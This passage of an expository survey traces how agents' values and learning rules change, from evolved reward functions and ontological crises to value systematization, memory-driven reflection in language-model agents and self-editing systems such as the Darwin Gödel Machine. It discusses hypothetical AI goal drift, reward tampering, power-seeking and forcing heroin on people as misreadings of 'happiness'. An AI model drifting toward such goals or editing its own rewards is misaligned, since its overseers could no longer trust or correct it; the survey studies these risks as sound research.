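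Built-in rewards for intermediate steps can speed up learning. Suppose an animal must make five correct choices in a row to produce offspring, with four options each time. Random choices will succeed in one sequence out of 1,024, so an animal rewarded only for offspring will need about 1,000 attempts before it gets any feedback. If each correct choice brings a reward, the animal needs about four tries to find each one, or 20 choices in all. It reaches the same fitness far sooner, but it values the choices as ends in themselves. Those rewards would mislead it if the environment changed and the choices no longer led to offspring.

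A reward can also mislead learning by omitting part of what fitness requires. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) studied a population of agents that could decide when to mate. When the agents learned from a reward based on energy, they lost interest in mating, so learning worked against evolution. Adding a reward for mating solved the problem. Learning then kept alive agents that would have died out under evolution alone.

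### Rewards learned across lifetimes

A designer can let a program improve a reward function over many simulated lives instead of choosing one directly. Zheng and colleagues did this in their experiment with the hidden goal. They found that a learned reward function could also train other kinds of agents, because it captured what an agent should aim for, and each agent could learn for itself how to achieve it.

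Sandbrink, Christian and colleagues (2024), in *Can reinforcement learning model learning across development?*, kept the agent's knowledge of rewards separate from its inborn tendencies. In each lifetime, their agent made 100 choices among ten options with unknown payouts. One part of the agent learned the payouts from scratch. The other part was a network trained over 500,000 lifetimes. In most tests, its only input was the agent's past choices. The two parts had equal influence on the next choice.

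In one test, the first option gave far more reward than the others in every lifetime. The trained network favoured it from its first choice, much as an animal might have an innate attraction to a certain smell. The agent scored about 1,000 points per lifetime. An agent that used a standard exploration rule, which favours options it has rarely tried, scored 908, and one that chose at random half the time scored 533.

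In another test, the best option differed between lifetimes. The trained network spread its choices at first and then settled on one option. The agent averaged 87.7 points, compared with 72.9 under the standard rule. The paper gives an error margin of 25.9 for the first average, which is inconsistent with its significance tests, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

The results were mixed when payouts could change during a lifetime, even though the trained network now received the payouts as input. With a 10% chance of change after each choice, the agent earned 47 points and the standard rule earned 43. With a 50% chance, the agent earned 12, less than the 17 earned by the agent that chose at random half the time. Inborn tendencies were most useful here when they reflected something that stayed true from one life to the next.

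The designers of such systems still decide what counts as a good life. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, tried to avoid this by simulating an ecosystem in which no formula defined success. Each creature inherited from its mother a set of reward settings and an expectation of how much reward each would bring. Its own experience updated both, and it passed the updated versions to its offspring. In Ackley and Littman's world, by contrast, a parent's experience did not affect the evaluator its offspring inherited.

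Bailey's population gave up a harmful behaviour that the initial settings had rewarded, came to favour helpful behaviours more strongly, and responded appropriately to new objects. No one told the creatures to survive, although the simulation supplied the kinds of reward they could adjust.

### The case against a separate value module

All these systems separate the part that evaluates from the part that acts, or at least the part that sets inborn tendencies from the part that learns. In *"Value Signals" and Adaptation*, a University of Sussex report, Rohde and Di Paolo argue that this separation is a mistake. They see a value module as a leftover from older AI, where designers tried to specify meanings in advance. Such a module is rigid, depends on particular inputs continuing to work, can handle only situations its designer foresaw, and cannot produce new values. They also cite a trade-off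 that Pfeifer and Scheier had already recognised, that a very specific evaluator leaves the agent little flexibility while a very general one gives it little guidance.

Their main evidence is an experiment with a simulated two-wheeled robot. It had a light sensor on each side that registered only whether the light was in view. Artificial evolution shaped its network to steer towards lights and to produce a signal that tracked how well it was doing. In the robot they analysed, the signal was near zero when neither sensor or only the right one detected the light, about 0.5 when both did, and about 0.8 when only the left one did.

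These ratings make sense only because of how this robot moved, since a light on the left is in itself no better than a light on the right. The robot turned right until its left sensor detected the light, drove towards the light with both sensors mostly detecting it, and then circled it with the light on its left. A reading from the left sensor alone therefore meant that the robot had arrived.

Rohde and Di Paolo then used the signal to guide learning. They kept the evaluator fixed and let evolution, standing in for lifetime learning, adjust the three connections from the sensors to the motors, keeping changes that raised the signal. The robot soon became worse at seeking light, and after 50 generations it steered away from it. Small changes in its movement were enough to break the link between having light on its left and being at the light. Rohde and Di Paolo call this semantic drift, because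 the same evaluator no longer rewarded light-seeking.

They conclude that a value module will have one of two problems. If its ratings depend on the agent's behaviour, learning will change that behaviour and make the ratings unreliable. If they don't, somebody has to fix their meaning in advance, and the module will be rigid.

### Norms from self-maintenance

Barandiaran looked for a source of value that did not require a separate module. A living thing has to keep certain quantities, such as its energy and temperature, within limits, or it dies. On this view, a process in the agent works well if it helps keep such quantities within their limits. The standard comes from what the agent needs to keep existing, so an observer does not have to supply it.

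Barandiaran's proposed mechanism is homeostatic plasticity, in which each neuron has a range of activity that counts as normal for it. While the neuron stays within its range, its incoming connections do not change. When its activity leaves the range, the connections change, ideally until it returns. The rule looks much like the earlier one:

Δwᵢⱼ = η · pⱼ · zᵢ · zⱼ

The term pⱼ replaces the broadcast signal V and depends only on the receiving neuron. It is zero when that neuron's activity is within its normal range. In an earlier model by Di Paolo, it weakened incoming connections when activity was too high and strengthened them when it was too low. Barandiaran let evolution choose the direction of these changes. If evolution arranges the network so that eating poison pushes some neuron out of its range, eating poison will change the connections, and the agent's behaviour may improve.

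Barandiaran tested this with simulated agents that had to tell nourishing food from poison. An agent lost energy steadily, but gained energy while it ate good food and lost it faster while it ate poison. Either of the two foods, A and B, could be the poisonous one. After 3,000 generations, the best agent always tried food A first. Its connections then developed differently depending on the result, and it came to prefer whichever food was good. When Barandiaran cut the signal about food quality to one motor neuron, the agent no longer adapted.

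The agent could learn this lesson only once. Barandiaran gave it the connections it had developed while A was good and put it in a world where A was poisonous. It kept approaching A, backing away and returning. Its behaviour also broke down after about 15,000 steps, several times the lifespan it had evolved for.

In a second experiment, food quality switched partway through life. The evolved agents coped well, but they did equally well with plasticity turned off, because they approached both foods and stayed only where the food was good. Homeostatic plasticity therefore produced a preference in one case but did not help an agent change a preference.

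Defenders of value modules can also point out that this design contains a good deal of innate evaluation. The agents had a sensor that returned +1 for good food and −1 for poison, although evolution had to find a use for its output. Barandiaran chose energy as the measure of fitness and deducted energy from agents when their neurons left the normal range. This penalty was hard to set because agents stood still to avoid a high one, while a low one had little effect. Barandiaran even classifies the crucial motor neuron as a value system. Although the evaluation is spread through the network, Batali and Grundy's argument still applies, because some of the evaluation has to come from outside the agent's own learning.

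They also have an answer to semantic drift. The Sussex robot's evaluator had evolved to assess one particular way of moving, and evolution had never tested whether it could guide learning. It relied on two crude sensors, and what their readings meant depended on the robot's path. Ackley and Littman's evaluators had inputs for health and energy, which mean the same thing however an agent moves, and selection could remove evaluators that led agents to learn harmful behaviour. Rohde and Di Paolo accept that brains contain structures like value systems and that these matter for adaptation. They also concede that an engineer can fix the meaning of a robot's values if the task is constrained enough. Their experiment shows that an evaluator can fail in this way, but not that every separate evaluator will.

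The claim that a module cannot produce new values is also too strong if its inputs can learn, as they could in a second version of Friston and colleagues' model. The problem of unforeseen situations is harder to answer. An evaluator that senses energy and health will give a good rating to a food that fills the agent up today but makes it infertile next month. Nothing the agent experiences while eating would correct the rating. Selection could correct it over generations if enough agents avoided the food for the population to survive.

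## How values change through association, reinterpretation and reflection

An innate evaluator responds only to what evolution or a designer equipped it to detect, such as a taste or a low battery. During its lifetime, an agent can come to value many other things, or stop valuing something it was built to pursue. Things that regularly come before a reward can acquire value by association. An agent's concepts can also change, so that an old value applies to new things. If the agent can reason, it may revise its values by reflecting on them.

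### Learning to value what predicts a reward

In *Plasticity in value systems and its role in adaptive behavior*, Sporns, Almássy and Edelman (2001) let a robot's value system change along with the rest of its simulated brain. Their model, Darwin V, controlled the robot as it explored an area containing objects marked with stripes or blobs. At first, the value system responded only to an object's "taste", which was good for striped objects and bad for blobbed ones.

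Each response of the value system changed two sets of connections. The first ran from the robot's visual neurons to its motor neurons, so the robot learned to approach stripes and avoid blobs by sight alone. The second ran from the visual neurons to the value system, so the sight of an object could come to trigger a value signal. This acquired value could then help to train further responses. When a sound reliably came before a bad-tasting object appeared, the robot first learned to reject the object on sight, and later to do so on hearing the sound alone.

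Sporns and colleagues also disabled acquired value. The value signal then no longer moved to events that came before the taste, and the robot quickly lost its learned avoidance. This is probably because a robot that turns away from bad-tasting objects on sight never tastes them, so the taste can't reinforce the avoidance. With acquired value, the sight of the objects can reinforce it instead.

How long an acquired value lasts depends on how the agent updates it. In temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, the agent corrects each prediction using what happens next:

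V(now) ← V(now) + α · [r + V(next) − V(now)]

V(now) is the value of the present event, V(next) is the value of the event that follows, r is any reward in between, and α is the learning rate. Suppose a light comes on just before a reward of 1, which ends the trial. With α = 0.5, each trial moves the light's value halfway towards 1, so it rises from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. If the reward then stops, the value halves on each trial and is about 0.11 after three.

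Now suppose that, from the moment the rewards stop, a tone sounds before each light. No reward ever follows the tone, but on the first trial it comes before a light worth 0.875, so its own value rises to 0.44. What happens next depends on whether the light's value keeps updating:

| Unrewarded trial | Light, if it updates | Tone before it | Light, if fixed | Tone before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
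| 1 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

If the light's value keeps updating, it is only a prediction of reward. The light can briefly train a value for the tone, but both values fade because the reward has gone. If the light's value is fixed, the light acts as a reward in its own right and can train new values indefinitely. The tone has the same value in both cases after the first trial, so seeing one acquired value train another doesn't show that the first has become an end in itself. To tell the two cases apart, an observer would have to withhold the original reward and keep watching. Darwin V's acquired value made its avoidance last longer, but this doesn't show whether the robot would still avoid blobs long after they had stopped tasting bad.

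In *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (2018), Herd, Read and colleagues call an actual change in an agent's preferences motivation drift. They think people are especially prone to it because almost any idea that predicts something good can become rewarding to them. This is how people learn to work for money, but it also lets them devote themselves to stamp collecting while their neighbours go hungry. The obvious way to prevent such drift in a machine is to hard-wire its goals. The machine would work out afresh whether each action it considered served those goals, and nothing that merely predicted success could become a goal itself. Its behaviour would then depend heavily on how it interpreted the goals it started with.

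### When an agent's concepts change

If someone decides that cows are pets, they may start protecting cows without caring about pets any more than before. Herd and colleagues call this representation drift. A change in what a concept covers also changes what the agent's values apply to. Si and Qin measured a different kind of change, in which a network's internal codes moved but the network kept sorting the old pictures correctly.

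A much-discussed example is an imaginary machine whose only goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, uses diamond because it seems easy to define by counting the carbon atoms that have covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* gives a more detailed definition, in which a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, whatever its number of neutrons, and the machine's score is the total time that such atoms spend bound to exactly four others.

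The difficulty arises if the machine learns physics after its makers have set the goal. Suppose its first model of matter treats atoms as basic objects, each labelled with its element, and its goal of making diamond refers to atoms labelled "carbon". Its next model contains protons, neutrons and electrons, and nothing in it has that label. If the machine decides that any cluster with six protons counts as carbon, the goal stays the same. If it has encountered only carbon with six or seven neutrons, it might exclude a nucleus with eight, which would change the goal slightly. It might also settle on something that has usually accompanied diamond, such as a reading on its detector, and fill the universe with whatever produces that reading. In all three cases, it would still be pursuing what it took to be diamond.

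de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls such an event an ontological crisis. An ontology here is the agent's model of what exists and how it behaves. If a utility function assigns numbers to the states in one ontology, it may give no number to the states in another. Designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people want changes in the world, and an agent that cared only about a signal might manipulate the signal.

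De Blanc instead proposes translating the utility function into the new ontology:

1. Describe the old and new models as finite sets of states. For each state, list the probability of moving to every other state after each action, and the probability of each sensory input.
2. Find a translation that turns each new state into a set of probabilities over the old states, and another that goes in the opposite direction.
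3. Test the translations by using one model to predict for the other. For example, translate a new state into old terms, predict the result of an action there, and translate the result back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly.
4. Adjust both translations until the total mismatch, over all actions and sensory inputs, is as small as possible.
5. Rate each new state by the average utility of the old states it translates into.

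In de Blanc's test, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best translation from ten runs of a simple search was:

| New square | Old square |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
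| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The agent's old utility was 1 for the right end and 0 everywhere else. After translation, square 5 gets 1 and the other squares get 0, so the agent still goes to the right end.

The choice of goal made this easy, because the agent could see when it had reached the end. Suppose it had wanted to stand on the third of the four squares instead. The same translation would give new square 4 a utility of 1 and new square 3 about 0.5, so the agent would go to square 4. This is correct if the original goal was to stand one step from the right end, but wrong if it was to stand two steps from the left end. Both descriptions referred to the same square in the old corridor, and the utility function contains no information that distinguishes them.

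De Blanc presents the method as a first attempt. It works for only one class of models, takes too much computation for large models, and does not cover agents whose sensors or motors change. Human goals are even harder to translate, because nobody has an exact definition of happiness. Herd and colleagues imagine an agent that starts by making people happy in ordinary ways and later decides, as it learns more, that forcing heroin on them would work better.

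### Whether preventing one change makes another worse

Herd and colleagues sort goal changes by what changes and whether the agent intends it:

| | The agent's motivation changes | Its representations change |
|---|---|---|
| Through learning | Motivation drift: a person learns to like mushrooms | Representation drift: cows come to count as pets |
| On purpose | Motivation hacking: an agent edits its own reward system | Representation hacking: an agent that values rabbits settles for simulated ones |

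They argue that designers face a dilemma. Hard-wired goals rule out motivation drift and make hacking less likely, but they leave the agent exposed to representation drift. A system more like the human brain, in which new goals form by association, limits the damage from representation drift but is more vulnerable to the other three changes.

Herd and colleagues' main example of this protection is a Christian who helps the poor in the hope of going to heaven, then loses their faith. Many people in this position go on helping the poor, whereas a hard-wired agent whose only goal was heaven would stop. They think these people continue because helping has acquired a value of its own, much like the light with the fixed value.

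Acquired values offer some protection against the effects of reinterpretation, but less when they depend on the same concept. If an agent gives equal weight to ten values and reinterprets one of them, nine tenths of its motivation is unaffected. If all ten refer to "people", a new idea of who counts as a person changes them all at once. This protection also preserves mistakes. A delivery robot that had come to like the third-floor kitchen because the staff there were helpful might keep going there after it learned that they had left.

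Rohde and Di Paolo's light-seeking robot comes closest to providing experimental support for the other half of the dilemma. Its fixed evaluator stopped tracking success when the robot's movements changed. In another experiment, they took robots that were already good at finding lights and evolved their ability to rate their own performance. Robots whose way of moving stayed fixed were better on average at both finding lights and rating themselves than robots whose way of moving kept evolving. A fixed evaluator can evidently become unreliable when the rest of the agent changes. However, these robots had no concepts to reinterpret, and the experiments did not test whether an evaluator that could learn would have coped better.

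Hard-wiring an agent's goals removes one protection against the effects of changes in its concepts, but it doesn't make those changes happen faster. Designers might be able to supply another protection. De Blanc's translation method carried a hard-wired goal through a change in the agent's model without letting the agent acquire new goals. If a similar method worked for realistic models, this part of the dilemma would disappear.

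The link between association and hacking is also weaker than it first appears. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) conclude in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of its modifications and judges the future by its current utility function. An agent could meet this condition with acquired values as well as innate ones, because the condition concerns how it evaluates plans. Herd and colleagues accept the logic but doubt that it would be enough in practice. Predicting the full outcome of every action and thought takes far more computation than relying on learned associations. An agent might also come to value new pleasures in general, in which case even its current values would favour tampering with its rewards. The dilemma therefore describes drawbacks of the designs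 they considered, which a better design could reduce.

### Replacing several values with one principle

*Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023) describes how an agent might come to treat several of its values as special cases of a simpler and broader one, just as physicists now treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Ngo's clearest example in ethics is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people, but they come to care mainly about maximising welfare, which accounts for many of those intuitions.

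Suppose the delivery robot has learned not to bump into people, block doorways or make noise. It might sum these up as "avoid disturbing people", and on most days it would behave as before. But if a parcel needed a signature from someone in a meeting, the new principle would give the robot a reason to stay out, because going in would interrupt the meeting. Its old values would give it no such reason, since it could enter quietly without touching anyone or blocking the door. Applied strictly enough, the principle would be a reason not to deliver parcels at all.

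Ngo sees a trade-off between simple values and conservatism, which here means keeping existing values. Utilitarianism is very simple, but it can overrule what a person used to care about. Someone who valued honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only for its effects, and start lying whenever it helps. Similarly, an AI that valued curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might come to seek power over the world. One that valued obedience and human morality might instead aim to do what people would have wanted under ideal conditions.

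Training could push an agent to systematize its values because neural networks tend to favour simple solutions. An agent might also reason about which principle best fits its values, and later training could build the conclusion into its weights. The opposite change, value concretization, is also possible. An AI that sought resources in general might come to care only about money if developers fine-tuned it on tasks where money was the only resource. Ngo calls the whole account speculative and thinks AIs may systematize their values much less than people do. Even people do it mostly in ethics and seldom feel a need to unify their tastes in food.

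One reader of Ngo's essay objected that an agent has no reason to replace its values with a simpler one. For example, someone who wants a gear to turn once a minute has no reason to want anything else after learning what the gear does in a large machine. If an agent values X, Y and Z, and a simpler value W would produce all three, it can use W as a shortcut while checking that W still serves the original values. The reader thought that people lose track of which values were the originals, but that an ideal agent would not.

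Ngo replied that the original values are often too vague to keep as they are. Two moral rules may conflict with no guidance on which takes priority, and a rule against lying does not settle every question about what counts as a lie. A broader principle can settle such questions, but doing so changes what the original values mean. Darwin's theory similarly changed the meaning of the old idea that animals were well fitted to their surroundings.

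The objection works for an agent with a complete ranking of outcomes, since that leaves no gaps for a principle to fill. Current language models don't seem to have such a ranking. Their apparent values change with how researchers ask about them, as the comparison of stated and forced choices showed. But vague values don't have to lead to a single principle. Another reader pointed out that an agent could settle each conflict with a special case, just as chess experts' rules become more detailed and full of exceptions. The outcome would depend on how strongly the agent prefers simple values, which nobody has measured.

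*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) predicts the opposite of what Ngo fears. It argues that humans have no single utility function because evolution spread control of behaviour across a huge variety of mechanisms, and that language models absorb a similar variety of values from human writing. Having many values keeps an agent balanced and adaptable in an unpredictable world, so the paper predicts that a superintelligence would not eliminate them. This is a good reason for an agent to keep several values, but it does not protect any particular one, so the agent could still stop caring about honesty.

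### How memory makes conclusions last

Until recently, whatever a language model concluded about its values was lost when the conversation ended. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (Subramani, Arike and colleagues, 2026) argues that these conclusions can persist once agents can save them in notes or weights. If several agents share a memory, a conclusion can also spread between them.

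Memory can give a rare conclusion lasting influence. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching an unusual conclusion about its goals on each task. Without memory, the conclusion affects about one task in 1,000. If the agent saves the conclusion when it first reaches it and consults it from then on, there is about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that it will be using the conclusion after 1,000 tasks.

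In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Herd (2025) gives the example of an agent that aims to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people. The agent decides that some animals or AIs are people and stores this as a new belief. Its stated aims stay the same, but because it has reinterpreted "people", it now applies them to many more beings. The belief would be harder to remove if a process like the sleep phase had moved it from a file into the weights.

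Subramani and colleagues list four things that could lead an agent to reflect on its highest goals:

- **Conflicts.** Helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty sometimes require different actions, and the agent may decide that one of them takes priority.
- **Developers.** Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out the values the company wants the model to have, asks it to reflect on those values and hopes it will come to endorse them as its own.
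- **Unfamiliar situations.** Where people have no clear preferences, an agent can't simply follow them. It has to work out what they would endorse.
- **New views of the world.** The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that personal identity consists of nothing beyond psychological continuity. It followed, Parfit argued, that there is no sharp line between one's future self and other people, so it makes no sense to care greatly about the one and not at all about the others.

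The last item is an ontological crisis that the agent tries to resolve by reasoning. Subramani and colleagues imagine a model that values the welfare of conscious beings and then becomes convinced that consciousness does not exist. It might keep caring about the everyday idea of consciousness, find something else to value, or decide that nothing matters.

Herd expects that this kind of reflection could make an agent's beliefs and values more coherent until they eventually stop changing, which Herd calls value crystallization. The beliefs and values the agent settles on may depend heavily on the order in which it thinks of things. Reflection and memory could therefore preserve good values just as firmly as bad ones.

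### Would an agent question its highest goals?

Researchers disagree about whether agents would reflect on their highest goals. Subramani and colleagues say several others do not share their view, and Herd found that knowledgeable readers of an early draft doubted the idea for various reasons.

The argument that agents would reflect starts from how they handle long tasks. Lucassen (2024), in *evaluating stability of unreflective alignment*, holds that such tasks require "stepping back", or leaving a subgoal to reconsider its purpose. In *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025), Herd imagines an agent that finishes sorting product reviews and asks why it was sorting them. It recalls that it wanted to judge the product, asks why, and recalls that a user had requested it. It could stop there or ask why it does what users request. Herd thinks it will usually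 stop but sees no reason to assume that it always will.

Herd accepts the objection that questioning a goal does nothing to achieve it, so an agent that wants to fetch coffee has no reason to ask whether it should want something else. But Herd says an agent still benefits from knowing exactly what its goal is. Training leaves a language model's highest goals implicit and imprecise in its weights, so the agent may have to think about them to work out what they require, and in doing so it could come to interpret them differently.

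Training may also discourage such thoughts. An agent that abandons its task halfway earns no reward, so reinforcement learning should make switching goals less likely. Herd replies that this pressure weakens once the agent stops switching during training. The agent's learned resistance to switching would then be just strong enough for the situations it met in training, and a new situation could overcome it.

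A commenter on Herd's essay distinguished reasoning about a goal from changing it. People can ask why they get thirsty, and even wish they didn't, but they can't reason their way out of being thirsty. Developers have spent an enormous amount of computation on making language models follow instructions, so this goal may be just as hard to reason away. The comparison depends on whether training creates something that, like the body's mechanisms for thirst, keeps working regardless of what the model concludes. Herd doubts that language models have any equivalent of the brain mechanisms that help people keep their values while they reason.

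Developers might try to let an agent step back and reflect where this helps with a task, and prevent it where it threatens the agent's goals. But the two kinds of reflection use much the same skill, so training against one could easily weaken the other. In the discussion of Lucassen's post, one participant hoped to control an AI's reflection this way, but another thought the whole approach was too difficult to be worth pursuing, at least for large-scale thinking.

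There is little evidence to settle any of this. As of September 2025, Herd had found only one study that directly approached the question. It tested whether GPT-4-era models moved sensibly between subgoals and the larger goals behind them, but did not examine how they reasoned about their highest goals. Herd also held one long conversation with Claude Opus 4.1, using leading questions. The model could produce many of Herd's arguments independently, but it needed a lot of prodding to examine the logic in depth. It also suggested, more or less spontaneously, preventing its future self from reinterpreting its goals. One guided conversation shows that a model can discuss these ideas, but not that it would raise them during its own work or act on them.

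*Angles of attack for continual learning safety* (2026) proposes giving a model a form of continual learning that could lead it to revise its goals through reflection, and studying how those goals shift. Such an experiment could give the same agent choices with real consequences within the test, both with and without the notes where it saved its conclusions. If its choices differed from its original ones only when it had the notes, something in them would be the cause. If its choices still differed after the researchers deleted the notes, the change would be in its weights.

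## Learning rules that can themselves change

During the office renovation, the delivery robot came to rely mostly on recent trips to update its map. This changed one number in its learning rule, but not the procedure. Other agents can change far more, including the weights they reason with and the program that writes their next version. An agent that can change more of its learning rule has more ways to improve, but there are fewer fixed standards for checking whether it has improved.

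### Tuning the settings of a fixed rule

*Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, part of an online textbook from the Japanese research university OIST, describes three settings that control how a reinforcement learning agent learns. Engineers often choose these settings by hand.

The learning rate is one part of a learning rule that can change. To average over roughly the last N experiences, an agent needs a rate of about 1/N. A robot in a building that seldom changes could use 0.01, which averages over about 100 trips. During a renovation, it might need 0.3, which averages over about three.

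The discount factor, γ, sets how much future rewards count. For a goal about n steps away, a reasonable value is 1 − 1/n, or 0.9 for ten steps. A value very close to 1 makes the agent far-sighted but slows its learning. With an average reward of 1 per step, estimates of future reward grow to about 1/(1 − γ), or 1,000 at γ = 0.999, so a single reward is very small by comparison.

The inverse temperature, β, controls how randomly the agent chooses. If Q(a) is the estimated value of action a, the agent picks it with probability

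P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(b))

where the sum runs over all available actions b. With two actions worth 1 and 0, the agent picks the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99% of the time at β = 5. Raising β gradually lets it explore early and settle down later.

In 2002, the neuroscientist Kenji Doya proposed that the brain adjusts these settings with chemicals it releases widely. Earlier work had linked dopamine to the error in predicting reward. Doya suggested that acetylcholine sets the learning rate, serotonin the discount factor and noradrenaline the inverse temperature. An early account of the idea from ATR, a Japanese research institute, notes that even primitive animals adjust to unforeseen surroundings without a supervisor, while most learning robots of the time worked only in laboratories.

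The idea that each brain chemical controls one setting of learning has its most direct support in studies of serotonin. Certain serotonin neurons in rats fire more while the animal keeps waiting for food or water, and several laboratories found that activating such neurons with light makes animals more willing to wait. But later studies also linked these neurons to switching between choices and to adjusting the learning rate. Noradrenaline neurons seem to promote the best action known so far when they fire in bursts, and exploration when they fire steadily. In a rival theory, acetylcholine and noradrenaline signal two kinds of uncertainty. The brain probably tunes its own learning, but matching each chemical to one setting seems too simple.

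Language models can now choose some of these settings. In SEAL, a model writes its own training data and can also pick its learning rate and the number of training rounds, MIT News reported. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) call the result a self-edit in *Self-Adapting Language Models*. Ordinary fine-tuning still uses the self-edit to update the weights, so the model adjusts the learning rule without replacing it.

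### Learning which connections should change

A single learning rate treats every connection alike. Miconi, Clune and Stanley (2018), in *Differentiable plasticity*, instead used gradient descent to train how changeable each connection should be, along with how strong it should be. Miconi, Rawal and colleagues (2020), in *Backpropamine*, then let the network control when its connections change. In their simpler version, the connection from cell i to cell j has this strength at time t:

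wᵢⱼ + αᵢⱼ · Hᵢⱼ(t)

The plastic part, H, changes as the two cells become active:

Hᵢⱼ(t+1) = clip[Hᵢⱼ(t) + M(t) · xᵢ(t−1) · xⱼ(t)]

Here w is the fixed part of the strength, α sets how much the plastic part can contribute, and x is a cell's activity. The clip function keeps H between −1 and 1. M(t) is an output of the network itself, so the network determines from moment to moment how much to change and in which direction.

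Suppose w = 0.2, α = 0.5, H starts at zero, and the two cells have activities of 0.9 and 0.8. If M = 1, H rises to 0.72 and the connection's strength becomes 0.56. If M = −1, the strength falls to −0.16. If M = 0, nothing changes. A connection with α = 0 would keep its strength of 0.2 for any value of M.

H returns to zero at the start of each simulated lifetime. Between lifetimes, gradient descent adjusts w, α and the connections that produce M so that the network learns better in the next lifetime. The formula for H resembles the three-factor rule from robotics, but in that rule an innate evaluator supplied the signal. Here M can depend on anything the network computes. The connections that produce M also change as the network learns, so what it learns can affect when it learns later.

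A second version handles delayed rewards by keeping a fading record of which connections were recently active, and M acts on this record. The design is based on the finding that dopamine in animal brains can affect connections that were active up to about a second earlier.

In one test, each lifetime had four random patterns, and the network had about 15 attempts to work out which one was the target. On each attempt, it saw two of the patterns in a row, answered whether the target was among them, and received a reward or a penalty. Networks that controlled their own plasticity learned to do this, but networks with ordinary plasticity or none failed. Self-controlled plasticity also helped in a maze with a hidden reward.

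The benefit was small in language modelling. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, fell from 104.3 to 102.5 in a small network and from 62.5 to 61.4 in a larger one with 24 million weights. Miconi and colleagues suggest that a network might eventually devise its own scheme for changing its weights. In their experiments, though, people fixed the form of the rule, and gradient descent could improve it only between lifetimes.

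### Undoing changes that do not pay

A self-modifying policy has no such division between lifetimes. *Reinforcement learning with self-modifying policies* defines it as a policy that contains the modifiable parts of its own learning algorithm, so it can change the way it changes itself. Jürgen Schmidhuber and colleagues, who worked on these policies in the 1990s, needed a way to judge a self-change whose main benefit might be to make a later self-change possible.

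Their answer was the success-story algorithm, which Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, used to undo changes that had not sped up reward in the long run. The agent keeps a stack of checkpoints, v₁, v₂ and so on, with the information needed to reverse the changes made after each. From time to time, it checks whether this chain of inequalities, which Schmidhuber (2017) sets out in a talk, still holds:

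R(t)/t < [R(t) − R(v₁)]/(t − v₁) < [R(t) − R(v₂)]/(t − v₂) < …

R(t) is the total reward the agent has earned up to time t. The first term in the chain of inequalities is the agent's average reward per unit of time since its birth, and each of the other terms is the same average since a later moment. If any of the inequalities fails, the agent undoes its most recent surviving change and checks again.

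Imagine that the delivery robot earns one point per parcel. It makes change A at hour 100, with 10 points, and change B at hour 200, with 30. Three later checks might go like this:

| Hour | Total points | Points per hour since the start | Since A | Since B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 45 | 0.150 | 0.175 | 0.150 | Undo B, keep A |
| 400 | 48 | 0.120 | 0.127 | – | Keep A |
| 500 | 50 | 0.100 | 0.100 | – | Undo A |

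At hour 300, the robot is delivering faster than it did in its first 100 hours, but B still fails because the delivery rate since B is lower than the rate since A. A then passes two checks and fails the third. In Schmidhuber's *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm*, every change can be undone at any point in the agent's life.

The rule credits early changes with whatever they made possible, because the rate since A includes everything that followed. Its weakness is that conditions may differ between the periods it compares. If half the tenants went on holiday at hour 300, deliveries would fall however good A was, and the robot would discard A. An agent with only one life can't replay the same weeks without A to check whether A helped.

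Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, from 2003, avoids trial and error by rewriting its own code only after it has proved that the particular rewrite would raise its expected utility. It can also rewrite the code that searches for proofs. But a proof depends on its premises, and proving that new code will deliver more parcels would require exact premises about lifts, doors and tenants. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe such approaches as impractical in real-world settings.

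### Editing the editor

The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 replaces proof with testing. A coding agent built on a language model rewrites its own code, and a program tests each new version and stores it in an archive. Any stored version can become the parent of later ones, so a version with a mediocre score may still lead to a better one. Over 80 rounds, the agent's score on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

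This works because editing an agent is itself a programming task, so a better programmer also makes better edits. An agent that learned to write better poetry wouldn't get better at editing itself. The machine also can't edit the hand-written procedure it relies on to choose what to improve next.

Zhang and colleagues removed this restriction. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts: a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the whole program, including itself. In each round, the software picks a parent from the archive, favouring high scorers that have few working offspring. The parent produces an edited version, which goes through the tests and into the archive. The team ran the system on two jobs at once. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The other was to write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot,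 with walking as the practice task and raising its body as high as possible as the final test. These are the median test scores from five runs, where 1 would be perfect for paper review:

| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| The same, adapted by hand to each job | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.000 | 0.213 |
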